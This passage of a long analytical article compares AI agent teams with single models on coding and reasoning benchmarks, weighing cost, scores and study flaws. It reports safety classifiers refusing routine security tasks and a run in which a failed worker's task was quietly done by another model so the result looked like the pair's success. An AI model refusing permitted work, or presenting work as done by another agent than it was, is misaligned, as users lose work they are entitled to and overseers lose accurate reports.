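Using the manager multiplied the cost or token use of a pass by 2.5 to 3.7 for the three models in the August version's price comparison. The bill for 100 puzzles rose from $3.41 to $11.71 for Terra and from $0.41 to $1.50 for Luna. Qwen3.8-27B's output rose from 7.4 million tokens to 18.6 million.

Adding a manager can still be cheaper than moving to a larger model. Luna with a manager solved 81.2% for $1.50, about the same as Terra alone at 80.8% for $3.41. Terra with a manager came within 2.4 points of Claude Fable 5 working alone, at a fifth of Fable's $61.11 cost. That gap is well within the noise. Switching models can work just as well. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash alone scored 88.4%, slightly above Terra with a manager.

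None of this shows that the manager structure caused the gains. The managed versions had more tokens and different prompts, and in the five-pass runs a program also tested their answers on the sample cases. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they made no equal-token comparison. They do have evidence that a longer single attempt would not have been enough for Qwen3.8-27B. In the August version, the model alone scored 63.0% with a limit of 128,000 tokens per answer and 65.6% with 250,000. But they did not test several separate attempts, which may help a model stuck in one line of reasoning more than extra length would.

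### The equal-budget control

A fair test gives the single agent the same budget as the team, either for one long attempt or for several independent attempts with a rule for choosing among the results. If an agent solves a task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 78% for *p* = 0.4 and *k* = 3. The agent can achieve that success rate only if the rule picks out a successful attempt whenever there is one. On contest puzzles, the sample cases help identify it but don't always do so.

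Terra with a manager costs about as much as three and a half single calls. To match the managed score, retries would have to solve about 7 of the 19 puzzles in every hundred that a single call misses. The August results suggest that chance plays a large part. The managed version solved 29 puzzles that the single call missed in at least one of the five passes, but this happened in all five passes for only one puzzle. Gao and colleagues have published the outputs of every pass, so anyone could run the retry control without new model calls by taking three stored single-call answers per puzzle, submitting one that passes the samples, and comparing the score with the manager's.

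*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require linking several facts. Each system could use the same number of tokens for intermediate reasoning. The team designs included a planner with a chain of workers, a debate, and a set of independent attempts with a judge. With only 100 reasoning tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the planner-led team averaged 36.4% and the single agent 29.0%. With 500, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the planner-led team 37.6%. At every budget above the smallest, the single agent was either best or statistically tied for best.

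They explain this with a result from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages a team member receives. If *M* is computed from *C*, the data processing inequality gives I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary therefore can't reveal more about the answer than the text it summarizes.

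The theorem assumes that a model can make full use of its context. Tran and Kiela accept that a team may win when a long or noisy context degrades the single agent's performance, and Qwen3.8-27B's endless reasoning may be an example. In coding, a worker also opens files that the manager has not read, so its report adds information to the manager's context. A single agent could open the same files, but it would have to keep their full text in its context. Tran and Kiela tested no coding tasks. The team did better in the one equal-cost test on repositories described so far, in which Gandhi and colleagues found that a plan from a stronger model helped more than repeated attempts by the weak one.

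### Central and independent teams

The broadest attempt at a matched comparison is the scaling study by Kim and colleagues, which tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. The version they described in January 2026 had 180 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture. Adding SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench has since raised the total to 260.

Each model worked either alone or in one of four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents work without contact and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a central team, an orchestrator gives work to three subagents for up to five rounds and checks what they return. In a decentralized team, the agents debate as equals, and a hybrid team adds some of that discussion to a central team. All five arrangements had the same task prompts, tools and total step limit.

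Teams with a central manager scored 63.1% on financial analysis, compared with 34.9% for single agents. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, the teams scored 28.2% and single agents scored 56.8%. A financial question can be divided into company filings, news and operations, which agents can research in parallel. Making an item in Minecraft may take only three steps in a fixed order, which a single agent could do in three turns, but the team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the inventory.

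The coding results offer little support for teams. On Terminal-Bench, central teams scored 27.8% and single agents scored 34.4%, a gap of about 1.3 standard errors. On SWE-bench Verified, central teams scored 50.6% and single agents scored 52.2%.

The budgets may not have been equal in practice. Across all six benchmarks, central teams had a success rate of 46.3% and single agents 46.6%, but the paper also reports that single agents had three times as many successes per thousand tokens. Both can be true only if the teams used more tokens, which would make their results even less impressive.

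Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in central ones. These figures use the token records of each run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how often teams failed. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Central teams failed 1.01 times as often as single agents.

An orchestrator that checks answers would plausibly contain errors better than a step that only joins them. Agents lost track of a fact they had already established in 8.3% of runs in central teams, compared with 24.1% in independent teams. But the error-growth measure did not predict success once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams (p = 0.66). The independent team is also a poor stand-in for repeated attempts by one agent, because it never selects the best answer.

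Kim and colleagues' main rule of thumb is that teams stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The statistical support for this is weaker than they suggest, because the p-value for the relevant term in their model rises from 0.004 under the standard calculation to 0.105 after allowing for similarities among results from the same benchmark. In the ledger study, models that started between 67% and 88% still improved, though they used more tokens.

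### Which role repays the stronger model

In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the same two roles, a planner and an executor, in five domains and varied the model in each role. The planner writes a "decision-complete" plan, which leaves the executor no judgment calls. Each step specifies the tool, its exact inputs and what to do with the result. The executor follows the plan but may try another tool if a call fails. Jiang and colleagues did not compare this with a looser plan, so it's unclear whether the strictness helps.

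They measured the value of each role by upgrading one model at a time. On clinical-record tasks, two weak models scored 60%. A stronger planner raised this to 88%, a stronger executor to 62%, and both together to 92%. The stronger planner added 28 points with the weak executor and 30 with the strong one, an average of 29. The stronger executor added an average of 3. The table gives these averages in percentage points for two kinds of upgrade: from a small open model to a larger one in the same family, and from MiniMax-M2.7 to GLM-5.1, both used through paid services.

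| Domain | Open models: planner | Open models: executor | Paid services: planner | Paid services: executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical records | +29.0 | +3.0 | +11.7 | +5.0 |
| SWE-bench Lite | +20.0 | −0.5 | +25.3 | +22.6 |
| General tool use | −1.5 | +12.6 | +1.4 | +2.5 |
| Mathematics with Python | −3.1 | +28.1 | 0.0 | +3.1 |
| Financial documents | −5.7 | +34.3 | 0.0 | +6.0 |

The clinical tasks depend on choosing the right query, so a good plan solves most of the problem. The mathematics and finance tasks involve long stretches of tool use, where a strong executor matters more. A strong planner helps with bug fixing in both comparisons, which fits the earlier evidence that plans help weak workers find the right place to edit.

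Planning is also the cheaper role to upgrade. The executor typically cost about six times as much as the planner (about four times on SWE-bench Lite) because it rereads its tool results at every step. The best team on SWE-bench Lite used GPT-5.4 as the planner and the cheaper MiniMax-M2.7 as the executor, and solved 76.2% of tasks. The same pair solved 48.1% with the roles reversed. GPT-5.4 in both roles solved 68.2%, and MiniMax in both roles solved 20.2%.

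Jiang and colleagues report that the best team has a 44-point advantage over a mixture of the two single-model teams at the same cost. Its advantage over the best result at that cost from any of their four single-model teams is 8 points, which is the more useful number for someone choosing a team. When they picked the best team on half the tasks and tested it on the other half, the same pair usually won, so its lead is probably more than luck.

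The SWE-bench scores are less precise than their reported margins suggest. Jiang and colleagues give margins of 2 to 3 points, but a 95% margin on all 300 tasks would be about 5 points. Every score with GLM-5.1 as executor is a multiple of 4%, which is consistent with a sample of only 25 tasks. A sample that small would have a margin of about 18 points.

The experiment also has no agent working without a planner, so it can't show whether the division of work itself helped. A smaller test on general tool use suggests that extra roles alone do little. Three models were each tested filling every role, and adding a third role to check the plan changed their scores by −2.0, −0.8 and +3.9 points.

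### When a weak manager can win

The reported 31% advantage for a weak manager with strong workers comes from a single comparison in the scaling study. On BrowseComp-Plus, a web-research benchmark, Claude Sonnet 3.7 directing Sonnet 4.5 subagents scored 42%, compared with 32% for an all-Sonnet-4.5 team. But another table in the same paper lists the mixed team one point below the all-Sonnet-4.5 team, which implies that the latter scored 43%. On average, centrally managed mixed teams scored 12.6 points below teams using only the stronger model.

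The results more consistently favored strong subagents under a weak orchestrator over weak subagents under a strong one. The scores were 42% versus 37% for Anthropic's models, 23% versus 18% for Google's, and 21% versus 19% for OpenAI's. Each gap is small enough to be noise, but all three go against the idea that the manager must be the stronger model.

Another counterexample comes from bug fixing. Jiang and colleagues found that GLM-5.1 solved 72% of their SWE-bench Lite tasks with plans from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that solved only 8.1% when it filled both roles. GLM-5.1 solved 68% with its own plans and 32% with plans from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. If these scores come from 25 tasks, the difference between 72% and 68% is one task, but the small planner clearly did not do much harm to GLM-5.1's performance.

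These results are compatible with ManagerWorker's failures under a weak manager if the outcome depends on which model makes the decisive choices. ManagerWorker's manager dictated much of the patch, so a wrong diagnosis could end up in the code. In web research, the subagents do the searching and reading, so a strong subagent can probably find the answer despite a vague brief. GLM-5.1 also had tools and could look for missing details itself, although it was told to follow the plan.

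A direct test would use the same bugs throughout and vary how much of the solution the manager writes. It would try weak and strong models in both roles and compare them with a single strong agent on the same budget. If this explanation is right, a weak manager should seriously hurt results when it specifies the exact code, and do much less harm when it only describes the problem and lets a strong worker investigate.

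## Planner and executor pairs building a Rails application

An agent that builds a new application has to choose its structure, and many of its choices depend on earlier ones. When an agent fixes a bug, the structure already exists and it changes only a few lines. In April 2026, the programmer Fabio Akita tested whether a strong planner and a cheaper executor could build a Rails application as well as one strong model. He reported three rounds of experiments in *LLM Benchmarks* on his blog, AkitaOnRails.

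In every run, the agents had to build a small chat application similar to ChatGPT. They had to write it in Rails, a framework for building websites in Ruby, and connect it to a language model through the RubyLLM library, with tests and a Docker configuration for running it on other machines. Akita scored the results out of 100 on eight criteria. As the baseline, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone in the OpenCode harness and scored 97 in 18 minutes for about $4.

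No pair scored higher than Opus alone, and Akita concludes that mixing two models isn't worth it for continuous coding work. His scores suggest that splitting the work between a planner and an executor adds little when one model already does the job almost perfectly. His cost figures support his conclusion less well, because they are rough and sometimes inconsistent, and a few of the pairs were probably cheaper than Opus alone.

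### Models that kept the work to themselves

In the first round, Akita gave the main model a subagent and urged it to delegate, with phrases such as "Use PROACTIVELY". None of the seven configurations he ran across Claude Code, OpenCode and Codex delegated anything. One of the seven is labeled "alone", so probably only six had a subagent.

Akita thinks the models treated the application as one connected job with no part worth handing over. Readers objected that his descriptions of the subagents were too weak, or that models avoid unfamiliar ones. Liu's theory that companies train models to work alone would predict the same result. Testing a job that divides easily, such as translating a hundred documents, would help distinguish these explanations. Akita expects Opus to split that job without prompting, but he doesn't report trying it.

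### Planners that could not write code

In the second round, Akita did not let the planner edit files or run commands, so every change had to go through a worker. The planners now made 5 to 15 hand-offs per run. In the third round, he moved the worker outside the planner's harness. Opus ran in Claude Code, wrote each brief to a file, started OpenCode with the cheap model as its only agent, and read the output before writing the next brief.

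| Planner and worker | Round | Harness | Score | Minutes | Akita's cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 alone | Baseline | OpenCode | 97 | 18 | $4.04 |
| Opus and Kimi K2.6 | 3 | Claude Code and OpenCode | 97 | 30–40 | $5–7 |
| Opus and Kimi K2.6 | 2 | OpenCode | 95 | 25 | $3–4 |
| Opus and Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3 | Claude Code and OpenCode | 94 | 40 | $6–7 |
| GPT 5.4 xHigh and medium | 2 | Codex | 94 | 30 | $1–3 |
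| GPT 5.4 xHigh and low | 2 | Codex | 94 | 53 | $3–6 |
| Opus and GLM 5.1 | 2 | OpenCode | 93 | 13 | $0.50 plus a subscription |
| Opus and Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | Claude Code | 92 | 25 | $5.77 |
| Opus and Qwen 3.6 Plus | 2 | OpenCode | 92 | varied | $0.50 |
| Opus and Haiku 4.5 | 2 | Claude Code | 90 | 19 | $3.49 |

Akita apparently ran each configuration once, so gaps of 2 to 7 points are weak evidence about any particular pair. In a larger Rails test, *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave eight models 21 small tasks on an existing application, with three attempts at each, and Ruby on Rails (2026) tells readers to allow for 5 points of noise either way. That margin doesn't transfer directly to Akita's scores, but a single run of a single task is unlikely to be more precise. Akita also grades the code by hand (AkitaOnRails, *LLM Benchmark*, 2026), so the scores depend on one person's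 judgment. Because the baseline scored 97, no pair could have beaten it by more than 3 points, which made the test much better able to show a loss of quality than a gain.

The harness also affects the comparison. In two of its three first-round runs in Claude Code, Opus called a RubyLLM method that does not exist, a mistake it did not make in OpenCode. The Claude Code pairs in round two avoided the error and scored 90 and 92, so within Claude Code, delegating seems to have improved on Opus working alone. Akita reasonably considers it simpler to switch to OpenCode than to add a worker. The harness may also partly explain why these pairs scored 7 and 5 points below the baseline. By July, AkitaOnRails (2026) had accepted that a generic harness can distort results and moved the Claude models to Claude Code for a rebuilt test.

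Akita recognizes one clear exception on cost. GPT 5.4 alone, at its "xHigh" reasoning setting, scored 97 for about $16. It scored 94 for $1 to $3 when paired with a medium-effort executor. But the planner and executor are the same model at different settings, so the saving may come from reasoning less rather than from dividing the work. A run of GPT 5.4 alone at medium effort would have settled this.

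### A worker that wrote nothing

DeepSeek V4 Pro seemed to complete the application in round two, but it had written none of the about 1,900 files left at the end. Akita found this in the logs after the model failed almost immediately in round three. DeepSeek's service returns the model's reasoning with every reply and requires the harness to send it back with the next request. OpenCode removed the reasoning, so the service rejected every second request.

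OpenCode recorded these errors in its event log without showing them to the user. It also offered the planner a general-purpose subagent, which ran on Opus. When the DeepSeek worker returned nothing, Opus could delegate to another copy of Opus and still obey the rule against writing code itself. The run ended with a working application and a list of delegated tasks, so it looked like a success for the pair. The failure became obvious in round three, when the planner had no other subagent to use.

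The free Qwen service in round two was also returning errors, which casts doubt on that pair's 92 points. Akita leaves the run out of his final comparison. Readers can't tell from a multi-model system's score alone which model did the work, but a harness could log which model made each edit and stop when the chosen worker fails.

### What the planner cost

In round three, the worker cost $0.37 with Kimi and $0.74 with Qwen. Akita did not log the cost of using Opus to direct them, but later estimated it at $11. He based this on about 14 successful hand-offs across the two runs, each taking three to five Opus turns at 15 to 25 cents a turn. Each hand-off cost 7 or 8 cents for the worker and between 45 cents and $1.25 for the planner.

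Akita describes the $12 total for the two runs as three times the cost of Opus alone, but the $12 covers two applications, compared with one for the $4 Opus run. His final table correctly divides the cost, giving $5 to $7 per application, which is still more than Opus alone. Even this comparison is uncertain, because Kimi needed five hand-offs and Qwen nine, which on Akita's ranges puts the Kimi run at $2.62 to $6.62 and the Qwen run at $4.79 to $11.99. Qwen therefore cost more than the $4.04 baseline, while Kimi may have cost less or more.

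The $4.04 baseline is in doubt because the round-one table puts the same Opus run at about $1.10, and Akita does not explain the difference. If $1.10 is right, even the lowest estimate for Kimi is more than twice the cost of Opus working alone. If the baseline is $4.04, Opus costs only 1.3 to 1.9 times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, not four to seven times as Akita claims.

Akita's 50-cent total for the GLM pair is also hard to believe, because it is supposed to include the Opus planner, and the planner in the similar Kimi run cost $2 to $3. Even with that much added, the GLM pair would cost less than $4.04, not counting its subscription, and it finished five minutes sooner than Opus alone. By Akita's final table, this pair should count as a second exception for anyone willing to lose 4 points.

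The price per token doesn't matter to many developers because they pay for a monthly plan. Another Opus call costs them nothing until they reach the plan's limit, while an outside worker such as Kimi adds a separate bill. Akita therefore considers the Opus and Kimi pair useful mainly for heavy users who regularly exhaust a $200 plan.

More recent results also suggest comparing a pair with cheaper single models. On Kotlin's (2026) benchmark of tasks in its programming language, Opus 5.5 and GPT 6 Luna together solved 69.7% in November for 35 cents a task. Opus 5.5 alone solved 75.3% for 84 cents. Sonnet 5.5 alone solved 68.0% for 22 cents and took less than half as long as the pair. The three results come from two harnesses, so they don't isolate the effect of combining models, but they give a developer who wants to save money little reason to prefer the pair.

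### How much the workers gained

Akita had already scored the three workers on their own. Their gains under Opus look dramatic.

| Worker | Alone | With Opus | Gain | Share of missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 46 | 93 | +47 | 87% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71 | 94 | +23 | 79% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 87 | 97 | +10 | 77% |

Akita observes that weaker workers gained more. As in the ledger study, they also had more room to improve, and the share of missing points each worker recovered varies much less than the raw gains. All three pairs scored close to Opus alone, which suggests that Opus's structural decisions and knowledge of the library mattered most to the result.

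Much of GLM's gain came from correcting one mistake. Working alone, it invented a way of calling RubyLLM that the library does not support, and the briefs from Opus gave it the real calls. A page of documentation in the prompt might have achieved the same at almost no cost, but Akita did not try it. GLM's starting score was also unstable. In mid-April, AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks Part 2* (2026) listed GLM 5.1 as one of only four models out of 33 whose code worked on the first try. Six days later, AkitaOnRails' *LLM Coding Benchmark (May 2026)* (2026) placed it in the third of four tiers. If the earlier judgment was more accurate, Opus added far less than 47 points.

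Newer versions of these workers need less help. In August, AkitaOnRails scored GLM 5.3 at 94 and Qwen 3.8 Max at 92 on the rebuilt test, with each model working alone. Qwen's score had risen from 51 after it stopped inventing parts of RubyLLM.

### Fifty edits and one application

Akita attributes his results to the way the parts of an application depend on each other. The chat code depends on the wrapper for language model calls, which depends on the RubyLLM settings, which depend on where the program finds its access key. A change to any of these can force changes to the others. The planner must wait for each result before writing the next brief, so a second model adds messages without letting any work run in parallel.

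He compares this to a program that makes three network requests. If each request needs the answer to the one before, the total time is the sum of the three, but if they are independent, the program can send them together and wait only for the slowest. Similarly, fifty independent two-minute edits take one agent 100 minutes, but fifty workers could finish in about two minutes, plus the time to write the instructions and check the results.

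Independent edits can also share the cost of planning. If an Opus plan costs $5 and fifty workers can reuse it, planning costs 10 cents per edit. But most of Opus's cost in round three came from supervising each hand-off. If every edit still needed three to five turns of checking, the planner would add at least 45 cents per edit, however many edits there were. The saving is large only if the work needs little supervision, for example because automated tests can check each edit.

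Akita tested only tasks that depend on one another. His project had no old code to understand, and he rates it as suitable for a very junior programmer. He says his conclusions might reverse for large batches of independent tasks. Other evidence is consistent with this. In the scaling study by Kim and colleagues, financial research divided well among agents, but Minecraft planning did not. Fortune (2025) reported that even a team with no coordinator did 57% better than one agent on the financial tasks. The programmer Matthew Rocklin found that his head agent delegated well but the parallel workers mostly ignored each other, and he would run them one after another next time.

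A planner can sometimes remove the dependencies before work starts. Osmani splits a small bookmarks application into a database part and a validation part, and gives each to a subagent that leaves a report. A third subagent reads both reports before it writes the code that connects the parts. This helps if the reports cover every decision the third subagent needs to know about, which is harder to ensure in a larger system.

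### Cognition's case against agent teams

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had made a related argument in June 2025, in a post by its co-founder Walden Yan titled "Don't Build Multi-Agents". *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025) quotes the post's two principles. The first is to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages", which limits what gets lost at each hand-off. The second is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions produce bad results.

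In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan uses the example of a Flappy Bird copy. One agent builds the background and another builds the bird, and the two parts look as if they came from different games. Giving both agents the full history would prevent some misunderstandings, but not conflicts between choices they make at the same time. In the deleted-account bug, one worker might change getUserProfile to raise an error for a missing user while another writes a page that expects None. The page would crash even though each piece of code is sensible on its own.

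Yan recommended a single agent that works through a task in order. For jobs too long for one context window, Cognition trained a separate model to compress the history. Yan accepted subagents that only read code and report back, although they can return contradictory findings. He was more critical of tools in which a strong model describes an edit and a weaker one applies it, because the weaker model can make mistakes when the description omits a detail. But he thought these limits would ease as models got better at judging what information another agent has.

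Companies that ran agent teams disagreed with Yan. Cosine's *You Should Build Multi-Agents* compares rejecting them to rejecting multi-core processors in 2005. The comparison partly supports Yan, because extra processor cores speed up only the parts of a program that can run independently. Cosine also has a commercial interest, since it sells coding agents built this way. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) reports that Cosine achieved a 31% improvement on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. But Cosine had trained its manager and workers for their roles, so the gain can't be credited to the team structure alone.

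Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that more agents will be trained to work in teams, rather than relying on elaborate prompts to do so. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, found less disagreement than the slogans suggested. Shortly after Anthropic described a team of research agents, LangChain pointed out that agents that mainly read are easier to combine than agents that write.

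Cognition has since moved in that direction. In April 2026, it said that the field had changed and that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes (Cognition, 2026). It now says that "a narrower class works", in which extra agents contribute intelligence while only one agent writes. One example is a reviewer that deliberately starts without the coding agent's history, an exception to Yan's first principle.

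Another arrangement, the reverse of Akita's, lets a small, fast model query a stronger one for advice. According to ZenML, Cognition's SWE-1.5 was too weak for this because it could not identify when to query the stronger model or what to query it about. Its successor did better, and pairing Claude with GPT helped on difficult problems. But if both models have to be strong, most of the hoped-for saving disappears.

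Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (March 2026) describes a product in which a main Devin gives parts of a job to other Devins, each on its own virtual machine. Several agents write code at once, which only loosely fits the single-writer rule. The suggested uses, such as testing an application page by page or replacing an icon library in independent pieces, resemble Akita's fifty edits.

In Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, Yan says that letting Devins message each other freely was chaotic, and that having one Devin divide the job into isolated pieces is what works day to day. Cognition also had surprising success leaving a single Devin running for a long time, and it rebuilt a Windows-like operating system. These are a company's reports about its own product, and they don't compare a managed team with a single Devin at equal cost.

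## Four Claude models as one team on Terminal-Bench 2.1

Akita's experiment used only one application, which each pair apparently built once. In August 2026, the software company Quesma ran a team of four Claude models on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five attempts at each. Fable 5 managed, Opus 5 did the work, Sonnet 5 checked it and Haiku 4.5 gathered information. The team succeeded in 78% of its attempts for $1,178. That would have placed it seventh on the official leaderboard, where every entry was a single model and most cost less than half as much.

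Quesma blames four mistakes in how it set up the team and still thinks orchestration is worthwhile. The run is good evidence that this team was poor value, but much weaker evidence for the four explanations, which rest mostly on comparisons between trials that also differed in other ways.

### Four roles in four files

Claude Code reads a project's standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md and takes its subagents from a folder of role files. The whole system consisted of one added block in CLAUDE.md and three role files. Each role file opens with a few settings, such as these for the verifier:

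```
name: verifier
model: claude-sonnet-5
effort: xhigh
```

A few lines of instructions follow. In summary, the four files told the models to do this:

| Role | Model | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Fable 5 | Plan the task and delegate it with self-contained briefs. Don't edit files or run commands that change anything. |
| Scout | Haiku 4.5 | Look around, report what the brief asks for, and change nothing. |
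| Executor | Opus 5 | Carry out one subtask, including edits, commands and debugging. Don't start more subagents. |
| Verifier | Sonnet 5 | Report whether the work meets the requirements and what is missing. |

Quesma kept the prompts this bare so that the score would reflect delegation rather than advice about the tasks. Akita's models had not used an optional subagent, but Fable 5 delegated when told to. It made 1,289 hand-offs, about 2.9 per trial, and the workers received only their briefs.

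### The team against its own members

The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists the cost of each full run of 445 trials, so the comparison is simple. These are some of the entries ranked near the team.

| System | Harness | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 alone | Claude Code | 83.8% | $553 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | Codex | 83.1% | $2,059 |
| Fable 5 alone | Terminus 2 | 80.4% | $439 |
| Opus 4.8 alone | Claude Code | 78.9% | $287 |
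| Four Claude models | Claude Code | 78.0% | $1,178 |
| Sonnet 5 alone | Claude Code | 74.6% | $288 |

Fable 5 therefore scored higher alone than when it managed three other models, and cost less than half as much. The board had no entry for Opus 5, the team's executor. The testing company Vals AI later ran each of the four models alone on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the Terminus 2 harness. Opus 5 scored 84.6% for 89 cents an attempt, Fable 5 80.5% for $1.43, Sonnet 5 74.5% for 53 cents and Haiku 4.5 43.8% for 36 cents. The team had cost $2.65 an attempt.

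This second comparison is rough because the harnesses differ, but it probably doesn't favor Opus 5. Vals AI's conditions seem harder, since Opus 4.8 scored 69.7% there in Claude Code and 78.9% on the official board. The most likely interpretation is that the executor would have solved more tasks without its manager, scout and verifier.

### Security tasks that ended in a refusal

Three tasks failed in all five attempts because Claude Code refused them. They involve a leaked secret, a filter that removes scripts from web pages, and a lost password. Each attempt ended after one turn, at no cost, with a message that Claude Code could not respond using Opus 5. When Quesma gave the same tasks to Opus 5 directly, in an ordinary Claude Code session, it solved them in all six attempts.

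Quesma concludes that delegation caused the refusals. A brief that only asks a worker to find a secret leaves out the original context, so it may look more suspicious to a safety filter than the full task does. The company admits it can't prove this mechanism.

Its control test also removed delegation and Fable 5 at the same time. Anthropic screens requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems that can block a request, and sets them more strictly for Fable 5 than for Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users to expect high rates of fallback to an Opus model on cybersecurity work, even routine work. The manager reads every task first, so Fable 5's classifiers could have blocked these three before any hand-off.

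The reported details mostly fit that explanation. The attempts cost nothing, whereas a manager that had written a brief would have used tokens. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a cybersecurity refusal that comes before any output is free. Replacing Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 as the executor made no difference, as expected if the block came before the executor started. But the error message named Opus 5, which had no trouble with these tasks on its own, and the single free turn might describe only the executor's part of the trial. One could test the two explanations by running Fable 5 alone on the three tasks and then having one copy of Opus 5 delegate them to another.

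Single models on the leaderboard also run into safety refusals, contrary to Quesma's claim. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials hit a safety refusal, after which Opus 4.8 took over. R&D World (2026) lists Fable 5 at 84.3% and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, at 88.0%. The classifiers therefore lowered Fable 5's score by a few points even without delegation, and its solo score stayed close to Mythos 5's because Opus 4.8 finished the blocked trials.

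Part of the gap between the team and the leader may also come from when they were tested rather than from teamwork. Fable 5's leaderboard run is from June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, in use from July, that flags harmless coding and debugging more often, and Mercor found that the re-released model scored roughly 10 points lower on its software benchmark. Fable 5 alone might therefore have scored below 83.8% in August.

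Subagents have also refused harmless work for other reasons. Rentier Digital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* traces a wave of refusals in April 2026 to three sentences that Anthropic added to every file a model read. The harness inserted these sentences, and the user never saw them.

Whatever the cause, this failure is fairly easy to fix. A classifier's refusal reaches the harness as a normal reply with a reason attached, so the harness can detect it and send the request to another model. Developers who use Anthropic's API have to turn this fallback on. Newer manager models may also need the fallback less, since Ruby on Rails (2026) found in September that Fable 5.1 "does security work now".

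Quesma estimates that crediting the three tasks would have raised the score to 80.5% and put the team in third place. The team solved 347 of 445 trials, and 15 more would make 362, or 81.3%. The 80.5% figure matches 347 out of 431, which suggests that Quesma dropped about 14 refused trials instead of counting them as solved. Either score would put the team third. That ranking assumes that Opus 5 would succeed nearly every time, but a model with an 80% chance on each attempt would still get six out of six about a quarter of the time. The corrected score would still be lower than that of Opus 5 alone.

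### An optional verifier

The manager called the verifier in 76% of trials. Those trials succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 43% for the others. Quesma never told the manager that review was compulsory, and thinks enforcing review would have made first place possible.

The company concedes some selection bias, because the manager only sent work for review after judging it finished. That bias could explain the entire gap. The manager had already set aside the attempts that crashed, ran out of time or produced nothing, so the same pattern would appear even if the verifier approved everything without reading it.

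About 107 trials had no review, and about 61 of those failed. If those failures include the 15 refused trials, which no verifier could have saved, then excluding them leaves about 46 failures and raises the success rate of unreviewed trials from 43% to about 50%. The team needed 26 more successes to reach the leader's 83.8%, so compulsory review would have had to fix more than half of those 46 failures without spoiling any attempt that was already correct.

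That seems optimistic. About 30 trials failed even after a review. Sonnet 5 is weaker than Opus 5, whose work it was checking, and the two may miss the same errors because they belong to the same family. Liu's review-only loop had barely helped, even with the stronger model as the reviewer. A better test would choose at random whether the verifier reviews each attempt that the manager considers finished.

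### Where the money went

Opus 5 accounted for 58% of the bill because it did most of the writing, and a trial's cost closely followed the number of output tokens (a correlation of 0.93). Fable had a higher price per token than Opus, although Quesma describes the setup as putting the most expensive model in the busiest role. Upstash lists Fable at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, Opus at $5 and $25, and Haiku at $1 and $5.

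The proposed remedy is to let Sonnet or Haiku do most of the implementation, but the savings would be limited. The executor cost about $683, which leaves about $495 for the other three roles. Fable 5, the team's manager, cost $553 working alone, so even with a free executor the team would have been only about a tenth cheaper. If Haiku had been the executor and used as many tokens as Opus, the total would have been about $630. Haiku would probably also have needed more attempts, since it solves far fewer tasks by itself.

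Quesma's claim that orchestration itself was cheap is also uncertain. The executor's share comes to $1.53 per trial, compared with 89 cents when Opus 5 solved the tasks alone in Vals AI's runs. The harness or the reasoning setting may explain some of the difference, but repeated exploration probably added to it, and the harness served only 48% of the team's input from its cache.

### Success after six hand-offs

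Trials with three to five hand-offs succeeded 90% of the time and cost $2.41 on average. With six or more, success fell to 50% and the average cost rose to $9.51. Quesma thinks the manager lost track of the task in the longer trials and kept delegating the same work, and recommends capping hand-offs.

A manager also delegates again when an attempt fails, so failure causes hand-offs as well as resulting from them. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and each attempt by a worker has an 80% chance of success on an easy task and a 20% chance on a hard one. The manager stops delegating a task once an attempt succeeds. In the first round, half of all attempts succeed. After two failed rounds, 94% of the tasks still open are hard, so only 24% of third-round attempts succeed. The success rate falls even though the workers are no worse and the extra rounds still solve tasks.

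The benchmark's difficulty labels are a poor guide to which tasks were hard for this team. The team solved more than half of the 89 tasks every time and seven never, yet Quesma found that its success rate varied little by label, at 85% for easy tasks, 79% for medium ones and 76% for hard ones. The small gap between labels is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that hard tasks were behind the drop at six hand-offs.

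The low end of the range is also hard to interpret because a call to the verifier counts as a hand-off. A trial that uses the scout, the executor and the verifier once each has three hand-offs, and a trial in which the manager skips the review usually has fewer. The benefit of three to five hand-offs and the benefit of review are therefore partly the same observation, so neither can confirm the other.

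Comparing trials of the same task would remove much of the problem. If a task's longer trials fail more often than its shorter ones, task difficulty can't explain the difference, but an unlucky first attempt still could. Only a cap applied to randomly chosen trials would show whether stopping at five hand-offs saves money without losing solutions.

### Unreliable more than unable

The team succeeded in 78% of attempts, and Quesma reports that it solved 93% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. Other counts in the post imply 92% (82 of 89), since the team never solved the three refused tasks or four others.

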